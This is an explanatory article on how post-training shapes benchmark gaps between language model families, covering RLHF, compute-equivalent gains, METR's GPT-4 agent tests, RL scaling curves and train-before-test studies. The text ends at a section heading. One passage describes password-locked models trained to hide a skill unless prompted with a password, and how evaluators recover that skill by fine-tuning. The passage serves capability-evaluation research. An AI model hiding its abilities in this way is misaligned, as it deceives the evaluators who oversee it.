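# Post-training effort and the measured capability gap between language model families

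## What a benchmark score reflects, and three meanings of a capability gap

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers, buyers and governments use benchmarks to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's score depends on what it learned in its initial training, on the further training its developer gave it before release, and on how the tester ran the test. If one model scores 60 and another 40, a difference in any of these could account for the 20 points, but people who use benchmarks usually take the higher score to mean a more capable model.

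The comparison is often between model families, which are sets of models from one developer that share a pretraining recipe and often differ in size, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Many families are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and train them further. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability available at a given date, and the best of them are mostly closed. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. A lag that comes from tuning, which other developers could copy, has different consequences from a lag in what the models can learn.

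### From base model to released model

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text by assigning a probability to each possible token, and it produces a passage by repeating this step. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's billions of parameters until its predictions fit a very large body of web pages, books and code. Lambert puts the usual amount at 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens in *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training.

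Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and then moved on to calendar facts and an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from that model, named Bush in one sentence, gave his dates in office in another, and stopped. Both outputs contained the correct answer, but a grading program that expects a short, clean answer might give credit only to Tülu.

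Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Most of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) makes the usual distinction between pretraining, which gives a model broad linguistic competence and knowledge of the world, and post-training, which adapts it to follow instructions, specialise in tasks and behave helpfully.

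In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce those responses token by token. When given a multiple-choice question, a base model may write another question instead of answering. After supervised fine-tuning, it answers with one of the options in the expected format.

Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In an example from Lambert's lecture, the prompt is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The preferred answer names the scattering of short wavelengths by air molecules, and the rejected one says that it is "basically just physics". Training on many such pairs makes a model's answers more specific. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a separate reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score *r*. The fit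 sets the probability that answer *w* beats answer *l* to σ(*r_w* − *r_l*), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model then generates answers, and training raises their average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization takes less computation because it trains on the pairs themselves. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop.

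Reinforcement learning with checkable answers uses a program instead of human judgment to score a model's answers. For example, the model might be asked when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and travels for 95 minutes. The model tries the problem many times, a program compares each final answer with 16:15, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A model that previously gave a time immediately may learn to write down the steps and check them first.

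Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, usually stronger, model. A small student that learns from a large model's worked solutions to train problems will start laying out its own solutions the same way, and it may pick up the large model's phrasing as well as its arithmetic.

These methods can raise scores substantially on nearly the same base model. Lambert reports that the average score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, rose from 35 to 48 between two versions while most of the pretraining stayed the same. But in the RLHF work that *Large Language Models* surveys, preference training lowered the model's scores on some benchmarks, and mixing pretraining updates back in reduced the drops without eliminating them.

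### Why post-training effort has no single unit

Post-training takes data, computing power, repeated attempts and skilled work, and no single measure combines them. People who want to compare effort therefore use proxies, which give conflicting results.

The simplest way to measure post-training effort is to count examples. By Lambert's rough figures, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used about 10,000 demonstrations, 100,000 preference comparisons and 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, two years later, used about a million demonstrations, a million comparisons and only about 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Adding up each list would make Tülu 3's effort roughly ten times as large, but the sum wrongly treats a demonstration and a reinforcement learning prompt as equivalent. According to Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand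 post-training*, a few thousand maths prompts in reinforcement learning can take a model well past the scores that supervised training reached with millions of examples.

Counting tokens rather than demonstrations accounts for length, since one demonstration may be a single letter and another ten pages. Token counts work well enough for supervised data. In reinforcement learning, however, the model generates its own training text, and the compute used per token depends on what the developer does with that text. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) converts between the two by counting six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of ordinary training, two for each token the model generates, and two more if an optional reference model also processes the text. The conversion therefore depends on choices about the training recipe.

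Compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), looks like the natural common currency. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, show why one total still leaves too much out. They split the compute of a reinforcement learning run into three terms:

C_total = C_search + C_learning + C_reward

A run divides its budget among search (generating attempts), learning (updating the model) and reward (scoring the attempts), and two runs with the same total can divide it very differently. In tests on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the best share for learning was about 72% when simple rules did the scoring and about 44% when a second neural network did, because the second network used up part of the budget. The tests covered one model family and few repeated runs, so the percentages may not carry over to other models, but runs of other models can also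 divide the same total differently.

FLOPs also don't convert into chip time or money at a fixed rate, partly because chips sit idle for much of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and at 5–20% in reinforcement learning. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an Italian model, shows the effect. Post-training took about 4,000 of some 250,000 chip-hours, or 1.6%, but only about 0.6% of the FLOPs, as calculated from the report's processing rates.

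The remaining measure of post-training effort is its share of the training budget, which varies enormously. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), which announces a coding model, claims that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model, but gives no figures to check this against. Even equal shares wouldn't mean equal effort. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget.

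Each of these figures also tends to leave out failures. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) is unusually open about this omission. Its ledger records about 17,205 chip-hours of supervised fine-tuning and 763 for the reinforcement learning run behind the released model, and it excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. A rival who copied only the recorded runs would benefit from the excluded work without doing it. No ledger records the hours people spent choosing the data and deciding which runs to discard.

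### Three quantities that "capability" can name

The word "capability" covers at least three measurable things, and different people need different ones.

Out-of-the-box performance, also called direct evaluation, is the score of a model tested as released. A company that wants to buy access to a model and use it unchanged needs this number. The score also depends on the harness, which is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools and memory, sets limits and does the scoring. Every test runs inside one. According to a footnote to Cursor's announcement, the Anthropic models ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, in Anthropic's harness, the OpenAI models ran it in OpenAI's, and Cursor's own model ran it in the benchmark's standard one. For the competing models, Cursor reported the higher of its own measurement and the public leaderboard's. This favors the competitors,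 but it also means that the bars in Cursor's chart do not all measure the same thing.

Model potential is the score a model reaches after every model in the comparison has been fine-tuned on the same task data. The term comes from Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, which calls the method train-before-test. Their leaderboard, LM-Harmony, illustrates the reason for it with a weaker student who crammed for the exam and a stronger one who is underprepared. A developer choosing a base model wants the stronger student, since the developer will do the preparation anyway. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, adds that developers can also use the method to compare half-finished versions of their own model before they commit to one. Model potential depends on the amount of training and the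 data used, so it is not an upper limit, and more or better data could raise it.

Elicited performance is the best score that evaluators get from a model with a stated amount of effort. They may rewrite prompts, add tools, allow many attempts or fine-tune the model, and they may use different methods for different models. Someone assessing the risk that a model could help a criminal break into a network needs this measure, because the criminal won't stop at the first try. A low score on the released model may reflect only refusals or a clumsy harness. Fine-tuning clearly belongs in evaluations of open-weight models, because anyone can do it. An elicited score is still only a lower bound on what a model can do, since more effort might raise it, so evaluators have to state the effort along with the score.

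### An invented example

Suppose two models, A and B, take the same test twice. The numbers are invented.

| | As released | After identical task training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 62 | 22 |
| Model B | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| Gap | 20 | 4 | |

The buyer should take B, which is 20 points better today. The developer who plans to fine-tune for this task would get nearly the same performance from either model and might choose by price or size. The risk assessor learns that A's score of 40 was a poor guide to what someone with training data could get it to do.

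The table does not support the conclusion that tuning accounts for 16 of the 20 points and capability for the remaining 4.

The main obstacle is that training can teach a model new skills as well as bring out those it already has. On what Interconnects calls the elicitation theory, post-training extracts and amplifies behaviour that the base model already contains. If that happened here, A could already do the task, and most of the original gap was a matter of readiness. But if the task data taught A a new method, then A was less capable when it scored 40, the 20 points were a real difference between the two models, and the training removed most of it. The table looks the same in both cases. Interconnects favours elicitation but acknowledges that post-training can teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. According to an Epoch AI analysis, more reinforcement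 learning lets models do tasks that they could not do before, however much computing they spent on an answer. If so, better prompting alone could not have produced some of the gains from training.

Scores also have ceilings. If 30 of every 100 questions have a wrong answer key or depend on facts that neither model ever saw, neither can be expected to score above 70. As released, A is 30 points below that limit and B is 10 below. After training, A is 8 below and B is 4 below. The gap between them shrinks by four fifths, from 20 points to 4, but A's shortfall relative to B's changes much less, from three times as large to twice as large. B's gain may be small partly because it had so little room to improve.

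Training both models on the same data may not prepare them equally. B may already have seen similar material, so that more of it adds little. The data's format or the training settings may happen to suit A's family. A narrow training set can even undo some of B's earlier tuning, in which case B's score of 66 understates what it can reach. Models do respond unevenly in practice. Zhang and colleagues dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve after training on the task.

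The remaining 4-point gap is just as easy to misinterpret. If the common training was too short to make up for B's head start, part of the gap still reflects the difference in preparation. The gap could also be noise, because on a test of 500 questions, with the two models' errors treated as independent, the margin of error on a 4-point difference is about 6 points either way.

The table supports only the narrower claim that this amount of this data removed 16 points of the gap on this test and left 4. To say more, we would want to know whether the 4 points persist with longer training and different data, and whether A's new skill carries over to tasks outside the training set.

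### Training on the test task, and contamination

B's head start may have come from training that prepared it for the kind of task in the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It means using knowledge of the kind of task in a benchmark during training, without including the test questions. It differs from contamination, in which the training data contains actual test questions or answers.

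GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems, illustrates the difference between training on the test task and contamination. A developer who trains a model on half a million other word problems is training on the test task. The model may well get better at maths, at least at problems of this kind, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not treat the practice as misconduct. They object that developers do it to different degrees, so one model family can look superior to another only because it was trained more on the task. A model is contaminated if its training data includes GSM8K's own test questions, even if a web crawl collected them by accident. It may have memorised the answers without getting any better at maths. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a training problem that copies a test question with the names and numbers changed.

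Memorised answers and task training call for different checks. Fresh questions of the same kind will expose memorised answers, but a model trained on the task will do well on the fresh questions too. Training the models equally on the task, as in the table above, evens out differences in earlier task training but does not remove memorised test answers. If some of B's 60 came from memorised answers, some of its 66 probably did too.

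Comparing only base models does not solve the problem either, because pretraining can also prepare a model well for benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the makers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instruction data in pretraining, that StableLM 2's developer rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering, and that the teams behind Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining mixtures by testing candidates on benchmarks.

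## Experiments that change post-training on a single model

Holding the base model fixed avoids the problem of unequal pretraining. If two versions of a model share a base, pretraining prepared both equally for a benchmark, so any difference between their scores comes from post-training or from how the tester ran them.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

In March 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an experiment of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4. METR wanted to know how much more capable a model might become after an evaluation if its developer kept improving it, or if someone stole the parameters and improved it themselves. The models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the researchers were able to test the base model alongside the versions OpenAI released in March and June 2023. They left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably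 had a different base model, so they could not have attributed a difference in its score to post-training.

Each model worked as an agent, with a surrounding program that let it take one action after another, such as running a command, until it finished the task. The simplest program offered two tools, one for system commands and one for Python code. The researchers ran all three versions of GPT-4 in it, then kept the June version and improved the program. They moved to OpenAI's own chat format, added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images, and finally had the model propose eight actions at each step and used a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best.

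The 195 tasks came in 12 families. An agent might have to repair a faulty server, copy a simple web game after trying it out, or estimate a quantity without going online. The largest family had 50 tasks from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the smallest had a single machine learning task. Agents attempted each task three times in families of fewer than ten, making 249 runs per agent. The repeats gave the seven small families about a third of the weight, although they contained only 27 tasks. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weight, which METR concedes is too much for a test of agents.

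| Agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simplest program | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, simplest program | 30 ± 6% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, all tools and reward model | 38 ± 6% |

The margins are 95% intervals. METR reports that OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points (the rounded scores differ by 25) and compares this to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate agent. METR's own improvements added another 8 points, but this gain was not statistically significant, and the experiment had too few tasks to distinguish a real improvement of that size from chance.

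The 5% for the base model is probably too low. The researchers gave it an example of how an agent behaves, but they spent only a day or two on its prompt, and a better prompt might have closed part of the gap without any training. They also kept some task families only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed at least once, which favours tasks on which agents of that generation differ. But the 8 points may understate what someone with access to the full parameters could have added, because the researchers had to fine-tune through OpenAI's public service, which allowed only supervised training.

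METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise an agent's capability dramatically once a competent developer has tuned the model for agent tasks, though it expected substantial room for improvement to remain. Scores were easier to lower, since two public agent programs of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than the simplest program using the same model.

### Converting a gain into pretraining compute

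Percentage points are an awkward unit for such results, since 25 points may be a large advance on one test and a small one on another. The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo replaces them with a model generation, which is a rough yardstick. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had already proposed a finer one, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the pretraining compute to get the same improvement without the extra technique:

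compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the model's pretraining compute. The technique raises the model's score, and C′ is the pretraining compute that a model of the same family would need to reach that higher score without it. A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score on this benchmark as much as using five times the pretraining compute would.

One of the paper's examples concerns mathematics. A model writes many solutions to a problem, and a second model, the verifier, chooses which to submit. The usual way to train a verifier is to reward it for predicting whether the final answer is right. Training it to judge every step of the reasoning instead raised the share of problems solved by about 8 points. For comparison, a model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute and the usual kind of verifier scored 72% where the smaller one scored 52%. If each doubling of compute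 adds the same number of points, then 8 points are worth 8/20 of that step on a logarithmic scale:

compute-equivalent gain ≈ 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The training itself took about 0.001% of the pretraining compute. It also required 800,000 human judgements of single steps. At five seconds each, these come to more than a thousand hours of labour, which the formula does not include.

Davidson and colleagues found gains above 5x for most of the techniques they reviewed and above 20x for some, usually with fine-tuning costs below 1% of the original training cost. They worked from published scores and ran no experiments, so a single estimate can be far off. Their survey also includes prompting and agent programs, which don't change a model's parameters. A technique's gain may grow or shrink with model size, and they suspect that combining two techniques gives less than the product of their separate gains.

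### Why a gain on one benchmark does not carry over

A compute-equivalent gain is specific to one benchmark. Toolformer is a language model of about 6 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times the pretraining compute, so its gain there is above 20. On question answering, Davidson and colleagues could show only that the gain is above 7. In translation, Toolformer did not improve significantly even though it could call a translator, so the gain is 1, meaning none. These figures are rough because Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different families, but the gain clearly varies by task, since learning to use a calculator helps where arithmetic was the obstacle.

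The unevenness can also come from how the gain is measured. Google's Minerva is an earlier model, PaLM, with further training on carefully cleaned papers in mathematics and science. The estimated gain from that training is about 1,700 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and about 5 on the easier word problems of GSM8K. The estimates differ by a factor of hundreds, though the improvements did not, because the formula converts points into the pretraining compute needed to add them, and that amount grows very quickly where extra pretraining adds few points. Suppose a technique adds 10 points to each of two benchmarks. If ten times the pretraining compute would also have added 10 points to the first, the gain there is 10. If it would have added only 2 points to the second, the gain there is 10 to the power of 10/2, or 100,000. When Minerva could also submit the most common of many answers,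 the estimate for MATH rose to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues regard some of these figures as implausibly high.

The measured gain also depends on what is being measured. OpenAI's InstructGPT has a gain above 3,900 when people rate how well it follows instructions, but no gain on many standard language benchmarks. OpenAI trained it to earn high human ratings, so the first figure measures how well it does what it was trained to do.

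A recent experiment suggests that training can improve a model's performance on one task and harm it on another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 48,000 maths problems, and trained a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. Both copies improved at maths, and the coding problems improved the second copy's coding, but neither copy improved on every task.

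The researchers then compared solutions to 240 questions before and after the maths training, using a language model to identify the strategy behind each solution. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the base model used three approaches across 16 attempts, while the trained model used binary search in all 16. Cheng and colleagues based a mathematical model on this pattern. In it, training makes a strategy more likely if it works on the training problems. Performance on another task improves if the task calls for the same strategies, and falls if it needs one that training has made less likely. The mathematical model is a simplification and matches only the broad direction of the experimental results, but it explains why a higher maths score may not bring a higher planning score.

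### How scores rise with reinforcement-learning compute

All these comparisons take a model before and after some fixed amount of training. How large a gain they find depends on where the training stopped, and for reinforcement learning there is now a way to describe the whole path. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour) on training runs and fitted this curve to them:

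R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far.
- R_C is the score at that point, the average share of correct attempts on 1,000 problems that the researchers kept out of the training set.
- R_0 is the score at the start of the curve.
- A is the upper limit, which the score approaches as compute grows without end.
- C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain has arrived.
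- B sets how steeply the score climbs around that midpoint.

With invented values of R_0 = 0.30, A = 0.60, C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours and B = 2, the model scores 0.45 after 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.54 after 10,000 and about 0.58 after 20,000. The first doubling of compute adds 9 points and the second only 4. For the same model and method, a tester who stopped after 5,000 GPU-hours would report a gain of 15 points from reinforcement learning, and one who stopped after 20,000 would report 28.

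The curve predicts well under the conditions it was designed for. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, then trained for 50,000 more, and the scores stayed close to the extended curve. The fits leave out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores move less regularly. The validation problems also closely resemble the training problems, because both come from the same collection.

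A is the limit a base model reaches under one training recipe and one set of data, and a different recipe can raise it. With the base unchanged, computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeated runs of the final recipe put the error on A at about 0.02, so a difference of 0.09 is unlikely to be chance. Using larger batches of problems and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised the limit. Both changes slowed the early part of training, so a developer who compared recipes on a small budget could have picked the one with the lower limit.

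The recipe's parts also depend on each other. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined their best choices, removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still mattered for a larger one. So two laboratories could start from the same base model, use the same compute, and level off at different scores because one knew more about numerical precision or batch size. Measures of post-training effort tend to miss this kind of skill.

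*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same curve to a system that learns to prove theorems, measuring compute as the number of answers the model generates. The fitted limit moved by only about 1.1% when the researchers dropped parts of the data. They still treat it as an additional measure and not as a substitute for long training runs, because nobody can run a model to infinite compute and observe the true limit.

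An independent test from October 2026 shows that a good fit can reveal little about the limit. Besides the curve above, Cheng and colleagues fitted a simpler formula to their two Qwen runs, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, with no upper limit. Over the first 200 steps, both formulas fitted almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on maths alone stayed closer to the formula without a limit, while the run on maths and coding levelled off, as the curve with a limit had predicted. Predictions for maths benchmarks and for the average score held up well in both runs, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable. The runs shared a base model and most of their data, so a developer looking at the first 200 steps would have had little reason to expect only one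 of them to flatten.

The size of the gain also depends on how many attempts the test allows. On BoxNet, a planning task the Qwen base model rarely solved, training on maths raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. On maths benchmarks, trained models more often scored higher than the base model with one attempt but lower with 1,024. This is one reason researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability.

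Pretraining still affects the results of post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* compares base models that differ in size and amount of pretraining text. It finds that a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, strongly predicts its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is a weaker predictor of the model's score after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. A lightly tuned model's score may therefore be a poorer guide to the quality of its base model than its score after longer training.

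### Releases that share a base model

Developers sometimes create a natural experiment by releasing two models built on the same base. The two public versions of GPT-4 in the agent experiment are an early case. In the best-known recent case, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as its general model V3 and published the parameters of both. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, the variant DeepSeek trained without supervised examples first, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used in pretraining.

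V3 and R1 share the same pretraining, but the difference between their scores is an imperfect measure of the effect of reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* points out that V3 was trained partly by distillation from an earlier version of R1, which DeepSeek had built on an older base. V3 had therefore indirectly received some reasoning training, and subtracting its score from R1's would understate the effect on a model that had none. R1 also went through supervised fine-tuning, which not everyone would count as reasoning training.

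Epoch AI therefore turned to pairs from OpenAI and Anthropic, for which it had enough data to estimate compute-equivalent gains. It fitted a curve from pretraining compute to benchmark score within a model family, read off how much compute would match the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute of the model without reasoning training. On GPQA, this gave a gain of about 9 for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, over GPT-4o. Estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet over Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 1 to 100, with about 10 in the middle. These gains probably required less than 20% extra training compute. On maths and science, at least, the post-training of 2023 had left plenty of room for improvement.

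Neither developer had documented that the pairs share a base, so the estimates rest on an educated guess about which model came from which. They also combine the effects of training and longer thinking, since a reasoning model writes much more before it answers. These effects can be partly separated in Claude 3.7 Sonnet because users can switch its extended thinking on and off. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would be the product of two factors of roughly 3. Even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the effect credited to training may come from longer answers.

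The gains were broader than those of many earlier techniques. Among the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had scores for such pairs, only about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models gained little on GeoBench, where the task is to identify where a photograph was taken. But reasoning training works best on tasks with answers that a program can check, and most benchmarks are of this kind, so these results probably overstate its benefits.

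### Recovering a capability that training has hidden

Researchers can determine whether post-training taught a skill or only brought it out by starting with a model that has a known hidden skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trains models to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contains a password, and to perform badly otherwise. An evaluator without the password then tries to recover the skill by fine-tuning, and the researchers can compare the result with the unlocked model's performance.

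Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often restored the locked skill, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the domain. So few examples can hardly teach a difficult skill from scratch. When an ordinary model improves sharply after equally light training, the skill was therefore more plausibly already present, though the test does not prove this for any particular model.

When evaluators had no demonstrations and could only judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often restored high performance, but recovery was less reliable than with demonstrations. This is probably because reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model produces, so there is little to reinforce if the locked model almost never gives a good one. A failed attempt at reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that a capability is missing.

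Skills may also be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform naturally. Locked models were trained to hide a skill they already had in full, and a little more training may undo that. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* acknowledges that natural failures may be different. A model that only half learned a method during pretraining might need thousands of examples to use it well.

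### From one model to two

None of these designs can settle a comparison between families. GPT-4 gained its 25 points from OpenAI's methods applied to OpenAI's base model, and we can't infer from that whether a Llama model would have gained 10 points or 40 from the same methods.

The few experiments here that included a second model give no reason to expect the same post-training to change two models equally. When Khatri and colleagues applied their recipe to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model than their main one, it reached a much higher limit and overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Cheng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems as Qwen. Both models got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved where the other got worse. The two models also started at different stages, because the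 Gemma model had already been through instruction tuning and the Qwen model was a base model. To find out whether a rival would change as much, an experimenter has to train both models from the same stage.

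## Giving 56 base models the same task training before the test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained 56 base models from many developers on the same task data before comparing their scores. They wanted to know why newer base models scored well above older ones that had used the same amount of pretraining compute. Developers of the newer models might have found better ways to pretrain, or put more benchmark-like material into the pretraining text. Most developers keep that text secret, so outsiders could not check directly, and retraining every model on identical text would have cost too much.

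The method returns to a practice from the 2010s, when researchers normally fine-tuned every language model on the same supervised data before comparing them on a benchmark. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, most of them switched to putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which is simpler but prepares a model much less thoroughly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect or forbid training on the test task, so they prefer to give every model plenty of it. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an edge. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

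### The models and the training data

The models range from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, lists all of them as "pretrained" on its leaderboard. The researchers checked that no model's technical report mentioned fine-tuning. They kept only models with a known number of training tokens because they estimated pretraining compute as six operations per parameter per token. By this estimate, Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, used about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. Llama 3 8B has less than an eighth of the parameters but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it used nearly as much compute, about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs.

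The researchers divided older from newer models at November 2023. From about then, technical reports begin to mention pretraining practices that prepare a model for benchmarks, such as adding instruction data. The paper lists 34 models from before that month, two from that month, and 20 from the first half of 2024. Eight of those 20 are Qwen models, and none has more than 20 billion parameters.

The main tests were GSM8K and MMLU, which uses four-option questions to test knowledge of many subjects. For MMLU, the researchers trained the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 maths problems (200 million tokens) from two public collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math. They fine-tuned all of each model's parameters, with three passes over the data. Even the maths training, at 600 million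 tokens over three passes, used only 0.2% as many tokens as the pretraining of Pythia, the family pretrained on the least text in the study. Fine-tuning all the models took about 10,000 GPU-hours.

### The lead at equal compute

A model with more pretraining compute usually scores higher whatever its date, so the researchers had to separate the effect of date from the effect of compute. They fitted this formula to the scores:

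A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

- A is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- C is its pretraining compute.
- c_e is the point on the logarithmic scale where scores begin to rise above chance. Below it, the first term is zero.
- α sets how fast accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute after that point.
- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one.
- θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
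- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on a test with four options.

Suppose that scores start to rise from 0.25 at 10²² FLOPs and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.15. An older model trained with 10²³ FLOPs would score 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. If θ is 0.07, a newer model with the same compute would score 0.47. These values are invented, but the fitted formula accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the real scores.

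| Benchmark | Lead of newer models as released (θ) | Size of the difference after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

The leads before equal training are statistically significant, but the differences after it are not. The researchers treated each family as one group when calculating significance, because models that share a recipe are not independent evidence.

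The gap closed because the older models improved. Many of them had scored no better than random guessing and gained ten points or more, while the newer ones gained comparatively little. One would expect this if the newer models had already received most of this training.

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate the lead that remains after equal training with a slightly different formula. They give standard errors of 0.9 points for MMLU and 3.2 for GSM8K, so the 95% margins are about 2 and 6 points. Any remaining lead on MMLU is therefore probably small, but on GSM8K the newer models could still be up to 6 points better at equal compute, which is about a third of their original advantage.

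The result doesn't depend on the exact cutoff. With the cutoff at September 2023 or January 2024, the newer models led by 6 to 7 points on MMLU and about 15 on GSM8K before equal training, and no difference exceeded 1.4 points after it. Dividing the models by training language instead of date gave a similar result. Models trained on both English and Chinese text led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and equal training shrank both leads to about 1 point. The two divisions group many of the models the same way, so the second result is only partly independent confirmation.

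The researchers also ran the experiment on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, which had already been through their developers' post-training. The newer models led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K. After equal training, the differences were 0.1 and 2.7 points. The developers' post-training had not closed the gap by itself, even though instruction data usually includes some benchmark material. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest this is because the developers of early chat models, such as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, were trying to please human raters and paid little attention to benchmarks.

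### Creating the lead and then removing it

If task training produced the newer models' lead, giving it to older models should produce a similar lead. The researchers copied each older model that had at least as much pretraining compute as the smallest newer model, and trained the copies on the task data for a single pass. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. These gaps are slightly larger than the newer models' actual lead, which is plausible because every copy had received the training and some of the newer models may not have.

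The researchers then trained the originals and the copies on the task data, and the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark. So the method can remove an advantage known to come from task training.

This was an easy case, however, because the copies got their head start from the same datasets that the researchers later used to give all the models the same training. A real developer's head start would come from other data, probably mixed into trillions of tokens of pretraining text. To see whether the two kinds of preparation look alike, the researchers trained a classifier to tell groups of models apart from their compute and accuracy alone. It could separate older from newer models 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K, where guessing would give 50%. After the older models had trained on 64,000 task examples, those figures fell to 52% and 53%. This is weak evidence that the two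 look alike, because there were only 56 models and the classifier was not very good at separating older from newer models on MMLU even before the extra training.

### Changing the format of the questions

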